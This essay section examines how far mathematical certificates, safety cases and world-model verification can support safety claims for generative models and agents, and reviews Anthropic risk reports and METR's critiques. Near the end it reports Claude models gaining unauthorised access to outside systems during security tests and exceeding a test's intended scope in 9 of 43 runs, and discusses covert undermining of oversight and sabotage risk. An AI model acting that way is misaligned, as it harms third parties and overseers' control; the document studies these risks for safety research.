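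A second theorem in the paper bounds the KL divergence between the constrained and original outputs by the energy of the control. The theorem appears to be wrong, because it treats a control that depends on the noise as if it only shifted the mean of a Gaussian. Suppose a single step draws a number x from a standard Gaussian, and the constraint is x ≥ 0. The smallest control that satisfies the constraint moves every negative number to 0, so half of the outputs equal 0, a value that the original model produces with probability zero. The divergence is infinite, but the theorem's bound is 0.25.

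The safety guarantee also requires the constraint to apply to the variables that the sampler updates. Many image generators work on a compressed representation that a decoder then turns into pixels. In preliminary tests with Stable Diffusion v1.5, satisfying the constraint in the compressed representation did not guarantee that the decoded image satisfied it.

### Writing down the forbidden set

The main objection to all these methods is that someone must first define "harmful" as a set of outputs. Gadginmath and colleagues concede that their certificate is "only as meaningful as the barrier function that encodes it". They tried using image classifiers and scores from CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a text, as margins for unsuitable content. These sometimes rated unsafe images as safe, so the condition held trivially and the sampler never intervened. A learned harm classifier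 has the same weaknesses as a learned reward, and a barrier certificate built on it would also certify the harmful outputs it rates as safe.

The objection is much weaker in some domains. Formulas can express the distance from a robot's path to a known obstacle, a motor's torque limit, and how far a trajectory deviates from a physical law. For a molecule, one can specify a minimum distance between atoms or list banned substructures, although toxicity would again require a learned predictor. In one experiment, Gadginmath and colleagues limited how sharply a robot's planned waypoints could change direction. Over 100 episodes, the average number of violations per episode fell from 14 to zero with no loss of reward. Avoiding collisions would be harder because the sampler would also need a model of how the robot and the objects around it move.

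If a program can compute s, a simpler safeguard is to check every finished output and discard those that fail. This keeps forbidden outputs from reaching users without requiring a proof about the generator. In the opening example, it would mean discarding one base-model output in a thousand. Built-in constraints are more useful when allowed outputs are rare, as with the bedroom window, which the base model would almost never draw by chance. They also help when time is short. The robot in the waypoint experiment acts ten times a second and takes 47 milliseconds to generate a plan, so it has time for only two attempts.

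The final check is impossible if no program can recognise the forbidden set. A barrier certificate does not avoid this problem, because its second condition refers to the same set. The engineer can only forbid a larger set that is easy to describe, such as every molecule that contains a certain element, which also excludes the harmless outputs in that set.

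## From a certificate to an assurance claim

A certificate bounds what one mathematical process does, but a customer or regulator wants to know whether a product is safe to use. Engineers in other industries connect the two with a safety case, also called an assurance case. The usual definition, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes, is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965.

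A safety case has a claim, some evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Developers are supposed to maintain it from the start of development until they retire the system, so they have to remove a certificate once further fine-tuning replaces the weights it covers. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that a system is safe outright from claims that it is safe only under stated constraints. Control theory can offer only the second kind of claim, and most of the work is showing that the constraints hold.

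### The argument, premise by premise

The strongest argument for a fine-tuned generator runs as follows:

- Sampler: the deployed program draws from the process that the proofs analyse.
- Optimum: for that process and the chosen reward, an optimal control exists, and its outputs follow the intended distribution.
- Training: the trained control is within a known optimality gap of the optimum.
- Target: the reward, or the forbidden set, captures what people want from the outputs.
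- Deployment: the prompts, settings and uses are the ones that the analysis assumed.

If all five premises hold, the deployed generator does nearly as well at what people want as any control of this base model could. For a claim about forbidden outputs, a barrier certificate can replace the premises about the optimum and the training, because it covers whatever control the training reached.

A tight bound does not make up for doubt about the certificate's premises. Suppose a certificate bounds the probability of a forbidden output at one in a million, but an auditor sees a 1% chance that the service is running different weights, for which the probability would be one in a thousand. The auditor's overall probability is then about 11 in a million. Tightening the certificate would hardly change this figure, but checking the weights file could reduce it to one in a million.

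### Who can check what

The developer can check the sampler premise by comparing a cryptographic fingerprint of the deployed weights with that of the analysed ones and by reading the code. Some discrepancies are harmless. For example, a common way of making Gaussian noise from 32-bit random numbers never produces a value beyond about 6.7 standard deviations. If an ideal sampler drew a 256 × 256 colour image in 40 steps, about 0.02% of runs would include a value beyond that limit. Excluding those runs raises the probability of any other event by a factor of at most about 1.0002.

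Other discrepancies, such as a change in a language model's temperature setting, matter a great deal. At a temperature of ½, the sampler squares each token's probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the earlier two-token language, this raises the optimal policy's chance of writing AA from 48% to 68%, so a proof about the original sampler would be wrong about the new one.

Outsiders usually have neither the weights nor the code. They need good reason to believe that a proof is about the system in question and not another, as Ammann points out in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

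A mathematician can check the optimum premise from a description of the method, given a bound on the reward and regularity conditions on the pretrained drift. The evidence is a proof that covers every model with the same design. The premise can still fail if, for example, the training recipe rescales rewards within each group of samples and so no longer maximises J.

Checking the training premise takes more access, because a customer who sees only finished images cannot estimate J. An auditor with both the fine-tuned and the base network can estimate it, and can also run the rejection sampler on a few prompts to get a confidence interval for the best achievable value.

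The target premise has to be judged from labels and reasons given by the people who will live with the outputs and by specialists who can recognize bad ones, because even full access to the network cannot settle it. Ammann expects this part of the work to become more important as AI takes over the search for proofs, because trust will then rest on the specifications and assumptions that people wrote.

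Whoever runs the service is responsible for the deployment premise. Logs can show which prompts arrived and which settings were in use, but they cover only the past. Ammann also proposes run-time monitoring to check whether new observations fit the mathematical model of the environment.

### Two generators

The argument fares very differently for a robot's motion planner and for a general text or image model.

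| Premise | Motion planner | General model, learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sampler | Holds; an engineer can read the loop | The developer can check it |
| Optimum | Not needed to avoid collisions | Can hold, under conditions |
| Training | Not needed to avoid collisions | No useful certificate |
| Target | Holds, by geometry | Does not hold |
| Deployment | Testable on site | Fails when users seek out bad prompts |

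For example, a warehouse robot might have a generator that produces 16 waypoints on a flat floor, so each output is a list of 32 numbers. The robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from the centre of a pillar. It follows straight lines between consecutive waypoints, which are at most 0.4 metres apart, but can stray up to 5 centimetres from the line.

If a segment is at most 0.4 metres long and both ends are at least R from the pillar's centre, every point on it is at least √(R² − 0.2²) from the centre. This distance must be at least 0.55 metres, so R = 0.59 is enough. The forbidden set consists of plans with a waypoint closer than 0.59 metres to the centre, or with consecutive waypoints more than 0.4 metres apart. A few lines of code can test each finished plan for both faults and stop the robot if either is present. The test uses the same numbers that go to the motors, so rounding errors in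 the sampler do not invalidate the test.

The company might also claim that its routes are nearly the best possible, for instance in smoothness. That claim does depend on the optimum and training premises, which an engineer can test at this scale. If rewards span a range of 1 and α = 0.2, the rejection sampler needs at most 148 base plans on average for each exact sample. At 47 milliseconds per plan, a thousand exact samples take less than two hours, but the sampling must be repeated for each new map or starting point.

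The remaining uncertainty about collisions comes from the warehouse. Someone could move the pillar, or a wet floor could make the robot stray by more than 5 centimetres. If engineers record 3,000 drives and the robot never strays further than that, they can be 95% confident that it would do so in fewer than about one drive in 1,000. The geometry is exact, but the collision claim is no stronger than that measurement unless the engineers widen the margin. The forbidden set doesn't include a person who steps into the aisle, so avoiding people requires a separate sensor and a separate argument.

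For the general model, the optimum premise is the easiest to meet if the reward is bounded and, for images, the noise is memoryless. The training premise fails because nobody has a useful bounding function. Rejection sampling works only prompt by prompt, and only when the range of rewards is small relative to α. The target premise fails because the reward is learned, although fresh labels can still support a claim about the average quality of the outputs.

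Users also choose their prompts. Suppose labellers find nothing harmful in 10,000 outputs for last month's prompts. With 95% confidence, the harmful share is below 0.03%. One prompt could still produce a harmful output every time if it made up less than 0.03% of the traffic, and its share could grow quickly once somebody posted it online. A proof that covered every prompt would rule out such a prompt, which is an advantage over testing. But the proof would need a formal definition of "harmful", and nobody has one for a general model.

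### Models that act

A model used as an agent writes text that other software carries out. It might run a command, read the result and then decide what to do next. Write aₖ for the model's actions and oₖ for the environment's responses. The probability of a whole transcript is

P(transcript) = Πₖ π(aₖ | history) · E(oₖ | history, aₖ),

where π is the model's policy and E describes the environment. Fine-tuning changes π and leaves E alone. E therefore cancels from the ratio between the fine-tuned and base probabilities, and a developer can compute the KL penalty along a recorded transcript without any model of the environment.

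The value function does depend on the environment. The agent cannot choose the response, so the value just before a response is the plain average of the values after it:

V(history, a) = Σₒ E(o | history, a) V(history, a, o).

As a result, the optimal agent no longer follows the tilted distribution, which would make lucky responses more common. Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and depends only on a fair coin. With α = 0.1, 99.995% of transcripts under the tilted distribution succeed, but the agent still succeeds half the time. This is the initial-noise bias again, and it can now arise at every response.

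One guarantee holds in every environment, though it weakens as the transcript gets longer. Suppose that after every possible history, the fine-tuned model's next-token distribution has a KL divergence of at most k from the base model's. Then over N tokens, fine-tuning changes the probability of any event by at most √(kN/2). Agents write long transcripts, and guaranteeing a change below 0.05 over 100,000 tokens requires k to be below 5 × 10⁻⁸, which leaves almost no room for fine-tuning.

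The harm also depends on E. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. The same commands would have harmed nobody in a sealed simulation, so a certificate about which commands a model writes could not be used to distinguish the two situations.

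Anthropic needed several attempts to establish which tests had been connected to the internet. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from tests where it believed the model could have had access. That scan missed another set, which contained the fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found no other case as severe.

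Getting the configuration right is not enough either. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, the model Claude Mythos 5 was asked to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and the evaluators had deliberately enabled internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Any certificate for that task would have needed a formal statement of the intended scope as well as a model of the network.

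### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to include the environment in the proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) calls for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Such a guarantee is built from three components: a world model, which describes how the AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines acceptable outcomes; and a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the warehouse robot, these would be the floor plan with its limit on straying, the rule about the pillar, and the geometric test.

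The definition allows the guarantee to be an upper bound on the probability of a violation. The world model needs to describe only the effects relevant to the specification, and it should be conservative where feasible.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that verifying a system against a world model leaves the problem unsolved: "you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough and that the verification is sound. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which starts by asking people what they are worried about. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers have understood the practical limits of such proofs for decades, and that we should be extremely sceptical of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near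 term.

Checking outputs against a world model is worthwhile if modelling the world is easier than predicting the neural network's outputs. It is easier for the robot, where modelling the world means surveying a floor. For a chatbot that must not contribute to serious harm, the world model would have to predict what readers do with the chatbot's answers, and the error of any such model is unknown. Making the model more cautious doesn't help much, because a model that allows for any reader misusing any answer would make the verifier reject every answer.

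The best argument for proofs over tests is that a proof covers every attack in a stated class. Tests cover only a sample of the ways a system can fail, and a capable attacker, perhaps with help from AI, will look for the ones they missed. This argument is persuasive for software, where the world model is largely what the program means and how the hardware behaves. However, an attacker can still use a method outside that class, such as bribing an administrator.

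A proponent's reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, treats the objections of Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds as the most substantive on record. Part of the reply is about securing cyberspace. A commenter on the post welcomes better software security but objects that "it's not really an AI safety agenda".

ARIA's programme has since moved in that direction. In its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeepers". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains why it dropped a planned round of funding for machine-learning research. General AI models were improving so fast that Dalrymple expected many of the needed abilities to arrive without the programme's help. The leading idea for a demonstration became a formally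 verified firewall for critical infrastructure.

By May 2026, the programme had moved the £18 million earmarked for that research into tools for modelling and proof. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the focus is now on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI and to politics, and does not concede the critics' point. Still, the change moves the programme towards problems whose world models are the easiest to write down. The programme would also verify the software that AI systems produce more often than the systems themselves.

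The plan still includes neural controllers, such as Ammann's example of a network that keeps a power grid stable. A direct proof may be intractable, so the toolkit would store learned certificates, such as the supermartingales of the previous section, with the world models they refer to. When a check fails, the counterexample would guide the next search.

The world model could also be learned. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a predictive model as they act and build a symbolic version of it for verification. It cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the error of such abstractions. That helps with the critics' first demand, but the error may be different in situations the agent has not met.

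### The evidence behind a current risk report

Large developers currently argue for safety differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims about the risk that its models might act against the company's intentions in high-stakes settings. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without detection. Another is that the models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The evidence includes experience with earlier models, experiments that deliberately trained models to misbehave, alignment tests and monitoring of internal use. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

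METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, published a review of this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

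None of this evidence was a proof about the trained network. The conclusion rested on tests, experience and judgement.

An argument from limited capabilities does not require a correct reward or a nearly optimal control. If a model cannot carry out a plan, its objective matters less. But the argument stops holding as models improve, and it depends on tests that revealed what the model could do. An optimality certificate would not replace this argument, because the best policy for a learned reward can include covert behaviour that the reward fails to penalise.

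METR's other reviews in 2026 follow a similar pattern. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and drew some of its confidence from weeks of public use without a major incident. That count of zero failures is weak evidence about harms that are rare or slow to appear. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's case that the same model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but later evidence, including its own evaluations, changed its view. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report, METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought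 the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it redacted nothing. Anthropic has since announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access, because it cannot publish everything that bears on safety. The public still sees less than the evaluators do. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

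A certificate should do better, since anyone with the network's weights can rerun the check, but companies keep the weights secret too. Ammann suggests adapting zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about hidden data without revealing the data, but says this needs further work.

A more basic obstacle is that there is often no precise claim to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies seldom make structured claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. An outsider could refute a bound on the probability of ending in a forbidden set F, but to state such a bound for loss of control, somebody would first have to define F.
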